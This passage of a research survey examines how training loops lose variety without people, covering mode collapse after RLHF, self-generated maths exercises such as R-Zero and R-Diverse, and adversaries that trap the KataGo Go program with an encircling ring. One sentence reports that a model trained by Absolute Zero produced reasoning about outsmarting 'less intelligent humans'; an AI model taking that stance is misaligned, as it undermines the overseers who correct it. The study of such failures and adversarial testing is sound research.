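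One limitation is that each request starts afresh, so the same "varied" answers can recur across requests. For example, given the opening "Without a goodbye", one model wrote three separate stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied 44,782 stories by 20 models. Under ordinary conditions, two characters drawn at random shared a name 7.3% of the time. Banning the most common names mostly shifted the repetition to other names. It worked much better to have the model propose several sets of names with probabilities, while a separate program counted the names already used and made the common ones less likely to be chosen. This cut the rate of shared names to 0.4%.

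One objection to the theorem about selected data is that it assumes an output's reward never changes, whereas real people get bored. If they tire of a style once it is everywhere, they will start to choose rarer ones, which could well slow or stop the collapse. The name counter in effect reproduces this boredom mechanically, without needing people.

### Where the variety is lost

If human preferences were the main cause of mode collapse, most of the variety should disappear when training on preferences begins. Early evidence partly supported this. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF made summaries less varied, both within and across prompts. But Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that the same study found no meaningful difference in diversity when models followed general instructions.

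Narrower output didn't make the models brittle, either. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, reports that models trained with RLHF concentrate on likely answers but generalise impressively to new prompts. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) offers some theoretical support. It assumes a simplified, linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features, and proves a bound on generalisation error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Four times as much data therefore halves the bound.

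More recently, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that much of the loss happens before anyone expresses a preference. They studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured the average distance in meaning between the answers. The table gives the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

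| Version of Olmo 3 | Training on example answers | Training on preferences | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The biggest loss of diversity came when the Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked examples written by two other AI models. No human raters chose outputs at that stage. Instruct learned from a broader set of sources and lost less at first, then more in the preference stage, where AI models had judged some of the pairs. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from the partly trained Think model, not the base model. RL-Zero skipped both stages and kept nearly all its diversity.

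Losing some of the base model's variety was also useful, because part of that variety consisted of different wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on one set of programming tasks and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. The trade-off is clearest in stories. Sixteen stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, against about 2.6 for Think and Instruct, but an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero's stories stayed as varied as the base model's but were preferred only about half the time. A reader who sees only one story is therefore better off with the narrower models, and would have to read several to notice the lost variety.

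Skobelev and colleagues show that training on examples need not narrow a model at all. They measure the probability that two independent answers to the same question match. For the three jokes, this is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 before sharpening and about 0.80 after it, a ratio of 1.7. They compared four language models with people who had answered three large opinion surveys. Before training, three of the models gave matching answers more often than people did, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on roughly 3,000 human survey answers, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Training on fewer answers could move a model further from the human level, and the model that began closest to it rose to a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before coming back down. In a similar test on computer programs, two of the models began more varied than human programmers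 and became less varied, moving towards the human level.

They also prove that the gap between the two matching probabilities is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much worse the model predicts human answers than a perfect model would. A model that predicts people well enough must therefore give answers about as varied as theirs.

This result doesn't rule out that preference training narrows a model's outputs, because preference training has a different target. If the reward contains typicality bias, even a perfectly trained model will concentrate its outputs on fewer answers than the base model does, and collecting more ratings won't fix this. The survey experiments do show that people's role matters a great deal, since having people answer for themselves can restore variety that having them choose between answers would remove.

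Some of the bias blamed on human raters also comes from the reward models trained to imitate them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined data used to train several popular reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, hardly more than chance. But in controlled tests on jargon, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of the pairs, because they chose the answer with jargon much more often than people did. Replacing the raters with AI judges, as Song (2026) describes in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, wouldn't obviously fix this. The AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested picked the more flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

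### Raters who disagree

The case against human selectors has so far assumed that they share one taste. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, drop that assumption. In their loop, group 1 makes each choice with probability q and group 2 makes it otherwise. With many candidates, the update becomes

p′(x) = p(x) · [ q · exp(r₁(x)) / E[exp(r₁)] + (1 − q) · exp(r₂(x)) / E[exp(r₂)] ]

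Variety survives because of the denominators. As group 2's favourites become rare, the average of exp(r₂) falls, so each remaining favourite gets a bigger boost whenever group 2 chooses. If the two groups' tastes don't overlap, group 1's favourites settle at a share of q and group 2's at 1 − q, even without real data.

The proof assumes that each group has its own set of near-perfect outputs, that the two sets don't overlap, and that the first model already produces some of each. It also assumes that neither group much likes the other's favourites. Outputs outside both sets must become less common in every round, which rules out a popular compromise. The model must also reproduce the selections exactly.

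These conditions are quite hard to meet even with only two styles. Suppose each group prefers its own style by a reward of R. Under the update, a style that has become rare recovers only if its supporters make more than 1/(1 + exp(R)) of the choices. This threshold is 5% for R = 3 and 27% for R = 1. For R = 0.1, the slight preference in the first example, it is 47.5%, so a rare style would disappear even if its supporters made 45% of the choices. A compromise can also replace both favourites. With equal groups and R = 1, a third style eventually does so if both groups rate it 0.7 of the way from the style they like less to their favourite.

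The experiments by Falahati and colleagues follow this pattern. The researchers repeated the test with ten kinds of object, using two rewards that each favoured one kind. Their entropy scores are equivalent to about 3.0 equally common kinds when each reward was used for half the choices, 2.2 when the split was 40 to 60, and barely more than one when it was 30 to 70. Adding more rewards, with the choices split evenly among them, increased the variety, to about 5.4 kinds with five rewards. In a simpler simulation, the model collapsed towards a compromise when the two favourites were close enough together. A small language model trained on two conflicting length preferences kept more variety in the length of its outputs when the preferred lengths were further apart.

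Real raters usually can't meet the assumptions in ordinary RLHF, because developers pool everyone's choices into one reward model. Skobelev and colleagues cite work showing that pooling raters with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by its rank across all voters. A pooled score has a single maximum (ties aside), so the original theorem applies and the minority's favourites disappear. Disagreement protects variety only if the groups' choices stay separate during selection.

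The disagreement must also be stable, which means it must come from groups with different tastes. Song reports that raters often agree too little on complex reasoning and coding tasks to give a reliable signal, but this isn't the required conflict if they disagree because they are guessing. In the choice formula, guessing only makes the reward differences smaller, so the collapse is slower but ends in the same place.

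Some evidence suggests that raters share tastes. Zhang and colleagues found typicality bias in every dataset they examined. In the reward-model training data, when only one of two answers had lists or similar formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. But these figures pool all the raters, so every rater might mildly prefer lists, or about two thirds might always choose them while the rest never do. The first case leads to collapse, whereas the second could preserve both formats if selection alternated between the groups. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to recruit people with different tastes and record who made each choice. According to the documentation for one set of rated images, its raters came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

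Even where the assumptions hold, people don't have to do the choosing. Falahati and colleagues call pluralism "a theoretically sound alternative to human oversight", and they used programs to supply the conflicting preferences in their image and length experiments. A developer who knows which tastes to preserve could write a separate reward for each and alternate between them, but finding out what those tastes are would still require asking people.

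## Language models that write their own exercises

Taste matters much less when a question has one correct answer, so a model that practises maths might manage without people if something else sets the questions and marks the answers. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the model do both. They describe this as learning from "zero data", although the model had already been trained on a vast amount of human text.

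### One copy asks, the other answers

R-Zero starts with two copies of the same language model. One copy, the Challenger, writes maths questions, and the other, the Solver, answers each question ten times. There is no answer key, so the Solver's most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of the ten answers that match it, the Challenger's reward is

reward = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

less a penalty for repetition. When five of the ten answers match, p is 0.5 and the reward is 1, the highest possible. When nine match, p is 0.9 and the reward drops to 0.2, because a question that the Solver answers so consistently has little left to teach it. Huang and colleagues call p the Solver's accuracy, but it only measures agreement. Ten identical wrong answers would give a p of 1.

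After a few steps of training on this reward, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions. R-Zero keeps those with three to seven matching answers and trains the Solver to give the majority answer to each. The next round begins with the improved Solver.

This works well at first. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, raised its average on seven maths tests from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, but fell to 46.5 in the fourth. Smaller models peaked sooner, the one with 0.6 billion parameters after one round and the one with 1.7 billion after two. All three stayed above their starting scores. But *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 4-billion-parameter model dropped to 42.9, almost the same as its starting score, when the same method was run for a fifth round.

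### A vote that confirms itself

Suppose the Solver gets a question right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%. With nine votes, the right answer wins only 27% of the time, and with 99 votes about 2%, so adding votes makes a wrong answer key more likely. Training then rewards the mistake, which becomes more common in the next round. Chen and colleagues call this kind of failure a self-confirming loop. Voting helps when the right answer is more common than the mistake, which is probably why performance improves at first.

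The Challenger's reward makes the problem worse because it favours questions that split the Solver's answers, which is where a vote is least reliable. A badly worded question with two possible readings can get as high a reward as a hard one.

Chengsong Huang and colleagues checked the votes against answers from GPT-4o. The majority was right on 79% of the questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Huang, the lead author, acknowledged to VentureBeat that this decline was a fundamental problem for the approach.

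Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline. In a second check, with Google's Gemini supplying the reference answers, the smallest model began to decline after a round in which 71% of the labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with only 49% right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-made data also causes a loss of variety, as in model collapse. Using one model for both roles gave worse results. That model's performance peaked after the first round, and by the third only 33% of its labels were right, perhaps because a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

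### Repetition that the penalty misses

R-Zero uses a penalty meant to keep its questions varied. It groups the questions in each batch by how much their wording overlaps, and a question in a group that makes up a tenth of the batch loses 0.1 from its reward. Li and colleagues found that this penalty fell during training while actual repetition rose. GPT-4o judged 71% of new questions equivalent to earlier ones at first, and 84% later.

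The penalty covers only the current batch, so it doesn't stop the Challenger from repeating last round's questions. It also compares wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can return as one about cars and wheels that is solved the same way.

Another measure of variety was just as misleading. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, counted the different two-word sequences in R-Zero's questions. The diversity score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps and then recovered, but only because the questions had become much longer, and longer texts contain more different word pairs. The questions also became harder for a fixed model to answer, which Yu and colleagues again attribute mostly to length.

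### Human examples, documents and program outputs

Yu and colleagues' remedy, R-Few, shows the Challenger between zero and five human examples each time it writes a question. The examples come from a random 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600) of the 232,000 questions and answers in WebInstruct. With zero examples, the Challenger works as it does in R-Zero. R-Few ranks the human examples and the Challenger's questions by difficulty, then trains the Solver on those in the middle of the range. Over 100 training steps, the Challenger's questions stayed about the same in length and variety.

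*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) bases its exercises on 20,000 web documents. A Challenger reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in it, and a Solver has to answer without seeing the passage. Early in training, a passage about the solar system led to a question asking for the Moon's diameter. Later, the same passage led to a question about how far an alien planet must be from its star for its moon to produce perfect eclipses. Because the answer comes from the document, a common mistake can't become the accepted answer by majority vote, although the Challenger can still misread the passage.

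In Zhao, Wu and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* (2025), the outside check is a computer running code. The model writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the output. The model then practises predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, or reconstructing the program from examples. To keep the tasks varied, the prompt shows the model some of its own past tasks and asks for something different. Using a fixed prompt instead lowered the average score on coding and maths from 46.8 to 43.8.

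Yu and colleagues compare these methods on nine tests of maths and general reasoning, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They ran R-Zero themselves and took the scores for SPICE and Absolute Zero from Liu and colleagues.

| Training | Information added from outside | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
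| Absolute Zero | Program outputs | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Ordinary training on all of WebInstruct | 232,000 human examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

### Do the human examples make the difference?

On the 8-billion-parameter model, a few thousand human examples improve on R-Zero, and 5% of the set does slightly better than all of it. On the smaller model, the whole set is still clearly better than the 5%. These results seem to be good evidence for using human data, but the examples are stored web data, as in the model-collapse experiments, so they don't test the effect of having a person present in the loop.

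It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the human examples, either, because Yu and colleagues kept them in all three reduced versions of R-Few that they tested. On the five maths tests, the 8-billion model averaged 67.6 with R-Zero and 71.0 with R-Few. Without the new selection by difficulty, R-Few scored 69.1, so the selection may account for more than half of its lead. R-Few also gives the Challenger preliminary training in the required format, and leaving that out also lowered the score to 69.1. The reported effects need some care, because the drop in maths from leaving the Challenger untrained is 1.9 points in the text but 3.0 in the table beside it.

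In R-Zero, Huang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on its own exercises, on human-labelled problems, and on a mixture of the two. The average scores over ten tests were 44.3, 45.0 and 45.7 respectively. The human problems helped only slightly, and the comparison doesn't show whether they would have prevented the later decline.

SPICE does not use the labelled examples that R-Few needs, but it does about as well, scoring slightly higher on the smaller model and slightly lower on the larger one. These gaps are too small to show which method is better, because two runs of a single method, R-Zero, differed by more than either gap. On the 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero averaged 46.6 on the same nine tests in Liu and colleagues' run and 48.2 in Yu and colleagues' run.

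Liu and colleagues also tested SPICE without its documents, and its score on their own set of eleven tests fell from 43.9 to 40.7. This is the cleanest evidence here that outside information helps. But changing the Challenger's reward while keeping the documents made a bigger difference. SPICE scored 44.9 with its own reward, which peaks when the Solver is right half the time, and 40.7 with Absolute Zero's, which is highest for tasks the Solver can only just manage. A loop can therefore waste good outside information by setting exercises at the wrong level.

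Using a stronger model to write the questions isn't a reliable substitute for this adjustment. When a fixed 32-billion-parameter model wrote them, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 45.6 on the eleven tests, compared with 46.3 with R-Zero.

People presumably wrote most of SPICE's documents, so it replaces labelled examples but still depends on human writing. Absolute Zero goes further because a computer produces every answer. Its best 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4 on coding and maths, compared with 48.6 for the best rival trained on human-selected problems, but it started from a base model specialised in coding. Starting from the same base model as the rival, Absolute Zero reached 46.8. In the table, it also scores below R-Zero, even though the answers it trains on are far more reliable, perhaps because practice with short programs is only partly relevant to the tests.

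Much of the benefit of human material seems to come from its relevance to the subject. In R-Few, examples from a subject mostly improved performance in that subject, although maths examples also helped in other subjects. Similarly, in SPICE, maths documents produced the best maths scores and general documents produced the best general scores. Someone who chooses this material decides what the model practises, and can make that choice once, before training starts.

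Zhao and colleagues argue that human-designed tasks could hold back a system more capable than people, because it would have little to learn from such tasks. They still want human oversight, but for safety rather than to keep the exercises varied, because one of their models produced a train of thought about outsmarting "less intelligent humans".

### Rewarding novelty

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler loop, in which the questions are fixed and only the answers can become less varied. The paper measures variety by how often a model solves a problem at least once in sixteen attempts. If a model knows several approaches, this figure should be well above its success rate on a single attempt.

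Training on majority votes can eliminate the gap between a model's success rate on a single attempt and its success rate over several. The 4-billion-parameter model initially solved 10.0% of the thirty problems from a 2024 American maths competition on a single attempt and 32.4% within sixteen attempts. After training on those problems with majority votes as the answer key, both figures were 16.7%, because the model solved the same five problems on every attempt and none of the others.

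Zhou and colleagues' method, EVOL-RL, keeps the vote but adds a reward for novelty. A second program measures how similar each answer's reasoning is to that of the others. Answers that match the majority score between 0.5 and 1, with more for unusual reasoning, while valid answers that disagree with it score between −1 and −0.5. With this reward and two supporting changes, the model solved 20.6% of the same problems on a single attempt and 40.9% within sixteen. It also improved on the following year's competition, solving 42.0% within sixteen attempts, compared with 30.0% before any training and 18.5% after training on votes alone.

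A short proof shows why a small bonus for difference can be enough to keep a model using several methods. If a reward depends only on correctness, a model that uses one correct method scores as well as a model that uses five, so nothing stops training from settling on one. Even a small bonus makes using all five score higher. However, the proof assumes that the loop can identify correct answers, which a majority vote doesn't guarantee. When the majority is wrong, EVOL-RL still penalises the right answer, though less if its reasoning is unusual. This slows the loss of correct answers, but the majority vote can still cause it.

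The novelty reward accounts for only part of the effect. Without it, success within sixteen attempts fell from 40.9% to 35.6%. Removing one of the supporting changes, a bonus for keeping the choice of each next word uncertain, lowered it to 31.4%. In another run, with 500 training problems, removing the novelty reward had a much larger effect, cutting the figure from 43.2% to 27.0%.

So a loop can preserve varied answers without human solutions or labels. This one still used a fixed set of problems written by people, so the experiment doesn't show whether a novelty reward would keep a Challenger's questions varied.

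### Longer runs without human examples

Li and colleagues tested this directly with R-Diverse, which closes both loopholes in R-Zero's repetition penalty. R-Diverse stores the questions from earlier rounds and penalises new ones that resemble them. Before comparing two questions, it translates each into a short program, so that puzzles with the same solution look alike whatever their wording. The Solver also trains on some old questions so that it doesn't forget them.

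With no human examples, the 4-billion-parameter model improved in all five rounds and reached 52.6 in maths, compared with R-Zero's 42.9 at the same point. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 56.5, compared with R-Zero's 53.1. Without the penalty based on stored questions, the smaller model finished at 49.6. This is fairly strong evidence that R-Zero declined because it measured variety poorly, and that better software could fix this without human examples.

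R-Diverse isn't completely closed, since it uses two other trained models to translate and compare the questions. In the last round, GPT-4o still classified 53% of R-Diverse's new questions as duplicates, down from 59% at the start. The Solver trained for only 75 steps over the five rounds, so a later decline is still possible.

Other projects use different methods to keep the questions varied. *Tool-R0* (2026) trains models to use software tools and picks each exercise's subject and number of tools at random, using weights that a developer sets. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) stores the causes of the Solver's recurring errors and generates new questions about them. *Learnable Curricula via Self-Play for Verifiable Reasoning Tasks*, a Stanford student project by Wen, found that self-made exercises collapsed without a strong push for diversity, but its successful recipe also mixed in problems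 from an existing curated set.

All these loops depend on exercises whose answers a vote, a document or a computer can settle. Translating questions into programs works for maths, but Li and colleagues warn that it may fail in subjects that are hard to formalise. Huang and colleagues see no easy way to extend R-Zero to creative writing or conversation, where several different answers may be good.

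## Go programs trained only against themselves

R-Zero's exercises went wrong partly because a majority vote can pick the wrong answer. Go programs that train by playing against themselves avoid this problem because the rules determine who wins each game, and their developers can run as many games as they can pay for. These programs are far stronger than any person, but an opponent who plays like a beginner can beat them with one kind of trap. They have collapsed into an exploitable strategy rather than lost variety in their output.

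### How KataGo learns

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. For any position, its neural network estimates how promising each possible move is and how likely the player is to win. Before moving, KataGo tries out sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. This search is measured in visits, each of which extends one line of play by roughly one position.

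Search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. KataGo therefore plays games against itself using search, then trains the network to imitate the moves the search chose and to predict who won. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

### Rock, paper, scissors

Game theory gives a reason to expect self-play to produce a safe strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, perfect play guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does. A strategy's exploitability is how much better than that result its most damaging opponent can do:

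exploitability = best opponent's average result − average result under perfect play

In rock, paper, scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, perfect play averages zero. If someone plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. The opponent's average gain, 0.25 points per round, is the player's exploitability. Playing all three moves equally often, in a random order, reduces it to zero.

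Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by training only to beat its latest version. It switches from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, yet the program ends up where it started. This can happen because the game is non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A.

The idealised remedy is to train against the average of all past versions. In rock, paper, scissors, that average approaches one third of each move, which nobody can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) cites such results as a reason to hope that self-play leads to robustness. It also cites an argument that real games such as Go become more transitive as players improve, so cycles should matter little among very strong programs.

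However, these results assume that the program can find the best reply to its past play, and Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. KataGo's search covers a tiny fraction of them and concentrates on moves its network already rates highly. If self-play never reaches a certain kind of position, the network gets no feedback on its estimates there, however many games it plays.

Results against similar opponents can't reveal such a gap. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*, a 2026 paper on a card game, found that closely matched programs were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them, although it tested each defence only once. Nobody can calculate a Go program's exploitability exactly, but training an opponent to beat the program gives a lower bound.

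### An adversary that loses to beginners

Wang and colleagues trained such an opponent, called an adversary. It started with a random network and played against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it started to win. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

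The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked well only when KataGo did little or no search. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

A second adversary was trained against the patched version with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games against that version at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It also won 97.3% of its games against the standard version, so the patch had not created the weakness.

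Extra search helped KataGo but did not remove the weakness. When standard KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The researchers also took five positions from games KataGo had lost, each at its last chance to win. Given a billion visits to find the right move, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

Yet the adversary plays Go very badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and over more than 2,300 games on a public server it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but most amateurs can beat the adversary. Cycles like this, as in rock, paper, scissors, were expected to fade away at KataGo's level of play.

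### The encircling trap

The second adversary sets its trap with a small group of its own stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones form a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, fills its liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the adversary set up the inner group at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could have saved its ring before move 189 with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might find. In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

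The ring shape itself seems to cause the mistake. The researchers compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, so that the ring was closed in one and broken in the other. The score and the best next moves were almost the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

KataGo's developer suggests that self-play produces too few rings for the network to learn from, and that its knowledge of ordinary groups doesn't carry over to them well enough. The explanation appears in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later research on the problem.

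Self-play may also have made KataGo easier to trap by training it out of moves that protected it by accident. Adversaries that beat the final version did poorly against a much earlier and weaker one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early version also failed to detect the trap, but made many unnecessary defensive moves, as beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group.

### Three attempts at a repair

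In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions that contained the trap. Online players found other versions of it, and the developer added those too, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. This stopped the known attack. The original adversary lost all 50 games against a version from May 2023 that used only 32 visits. But after further training against the repaired program, the adversary won 47% of its games when the program used 4,096 visits.

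Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new adversaries against each finished program.

| Repair | Type of fresh attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Encircling | 4,096 | 65% |
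| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Encircling | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Encircling, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Encircling, last in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| New architecture | Encircling | 65,536 | 78% |

A different attack, the "gift" attack, gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo plays as if it could capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids this, and a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. According to KataGo's developer, the same shape is common and harmless in ordinary games, where the rule almost never matters, so the network hasn't learned the exception. More search fixes this error fairly easily but is less effective against the encircling attack. *Beyond the Board* reports that the encircling attack won 27% of games against the December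 2023 version even at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues' second repair was to train KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against, and it was harder to attack when it searched deeply. At 4,096 visits, the separately trained adversary in the table won only 4% of its games. But that adversary had used less than 5% as much computing power as the defended program, and 512 visits are already enough for superhuman play.

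Every adversary in the arms race used some version of the ring. To a person, the versions look almost the same and are about equally easy to stop. The developer explains that they are difficult for the program because rings can differ in size, in how solidly they connect, in the state of the group inside and in how many liberties each group has, which allows an enormous number of combinations. Each adversary finds one or two that work and gains little from finding more, so each round of defence covers only a small part of the problem.

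The remaining repair was to change the network's design, in case that caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and so might fail to recognise a large ring. Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained the new program only on its own games. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which had never played it, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retrained adversary won 78% at 65,536.

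### A single opponent as the cause

With convolutional networks ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely cause. Playing an opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way may discourage exploration, and the program may settle on a way of judging groups that works against its copy but fails on rings. Rings rarely appear in self-play, which fits this explanation well.

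Tseng and colleagues' suggestion that the weakness comes from self-play is still a hypothesis. The transformer experiment changed the network but kept the self-play, so it didn't test the effect of different opponents. Tseng and colleagues also accept that the weakness might come from deep learning more generally. Testing their suggestion would require training two otherwise identical programs from scratch, one against itself and the other against a varied set of opponents, and then attacking both equally hard.

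A network that combined convolutions with a transformer also misjudged rings of stones, though less often than a purely convolutional network of similar size. It had apparently learned by imitating recorded games, which is slight evidence that self-play alone isn't to blame. But some of those games probably came from programs trained by self-play, and others may have contained few rings.

### The weakness in 2026

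The most recent of these win rates are from 2024, but there are signs that the problem has lasted. Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the top Go programs by "playing dumb", according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He said that the player makes messy moves and the program follows along and gradually loses, even with a nine-stone head start. He added that the idea came from people who had used very weak programs to attack strong ones. His remark is much weaker evidence than a counted series of games, but it matches what Wang and colleagues found.

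A more famous result from the same summer doesn't show that KataGo is still vulnerable to rings. In July 2026, the top-ranked Korean player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1, which PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls a first. Shin had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin won the second game by four and a half points with ordinary strong Go, helped by the handicap. He chose an opening that quickly settled much of the board, then defended his lead through 299 moves.

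### What people contributed

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a practice partner since 2019, so they had many chances to find the trap by accident. As far as Wang and colleagues know, however, nobody had exploited this weakness before their adversary did. The surprise that human opponents are often expected to provide came instead from a program, though people had set its goal and chosen its target.

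People understood the trap well once the adversary had found it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to set the trap without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server, and also won after giving it head starts of three, five and nine stones. A human professional with a nine-stone head start would be almost certain to beat any opponent.

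People also used the trap against other programs more successfully than the adversary did. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won just 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Pelrine beat Leela Zero when it was using 100,000 visits per move, and other people used the trap successfully against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. A person can also explain the defence to a novice, whereas KataGo failed to learn a general defence from a large number of examples.

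People also supplied the rule against early passing and the hand-made positions. Human knowledge works best as a repair when the problem is easy to define. One example is the ladder, a zigzag chase across the board that beginners learn early. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders. KataGo, by contrast, has a hand-designed input that marks the stones a ladder can capture. No one has written an equally simple input for KataGo that marks whether a ring is safe, and a list of examples covers only the rings it includes.

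The affected programs can't be used to tell whether training on human games would have prevented the weakness. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo learn mainly by self-play. FineArt and Golaxy are closed, so outsiders can only guess how they learned, though Tseng and colleagues think they follow similar principles. Human games also might not help much. KataGo's developer describes rings as normally very rare, so a large archive of ordinary human games might contain few useful examples. Deliberately chosen positions would be better, but the first repair already used those.

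### Training against varied machine opponents

If training against an identical opponent narrows what a program learns, training against a group of different opponents might prevent that without involving people. Tseng and colleagues recommend trying such methods, including policy-space response oracles, which keep a collection of strategies, train a new one against a mixture of them, and add it to the collection. They didn't test this approach on KataGo. Research on competitive problems shows that adding more opponents doesn't automatically help.

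*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training a controller for two simulated wind turbines. The front turbine slows the wind that reaches the one behind it, so angling the front one slightly can increase the total power. An adversary falsified the readings for wind, power and turbine angle to make the controller choose badly. Some controllers trained only against the newest adversary, and others trained against adversaries chosen at random from all the earlier ones. A third method trained the controller and the adversary at the same time.

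Training against only the newest adversary worked best. In its worst case, the selected controller still produced 7.9% more power than turbines that just faced the wind. A controller trained with random sensor errors lost 39% in its worst case, and under attack it turned the turbines so far that real ones would probably have broken. Random errors add variety to training, but they aren't coordinated as an adversary's are.

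This is only weak evidence against using a varied set of opponents. Quick and colleagues warn that results vary greatly between training runs. They also chose the best controller from each series by its average score against the adversaries, then tested it on some of the same adversaries. Some controllers trained against only the newest adversary also lost the ability to handle normal conditions or random errors. Controllers trained against all the earlier adversaries usually did better in those conditions. KataGo's arms race avoided this problem, probably because its training data still included games from all the earlier rounds.

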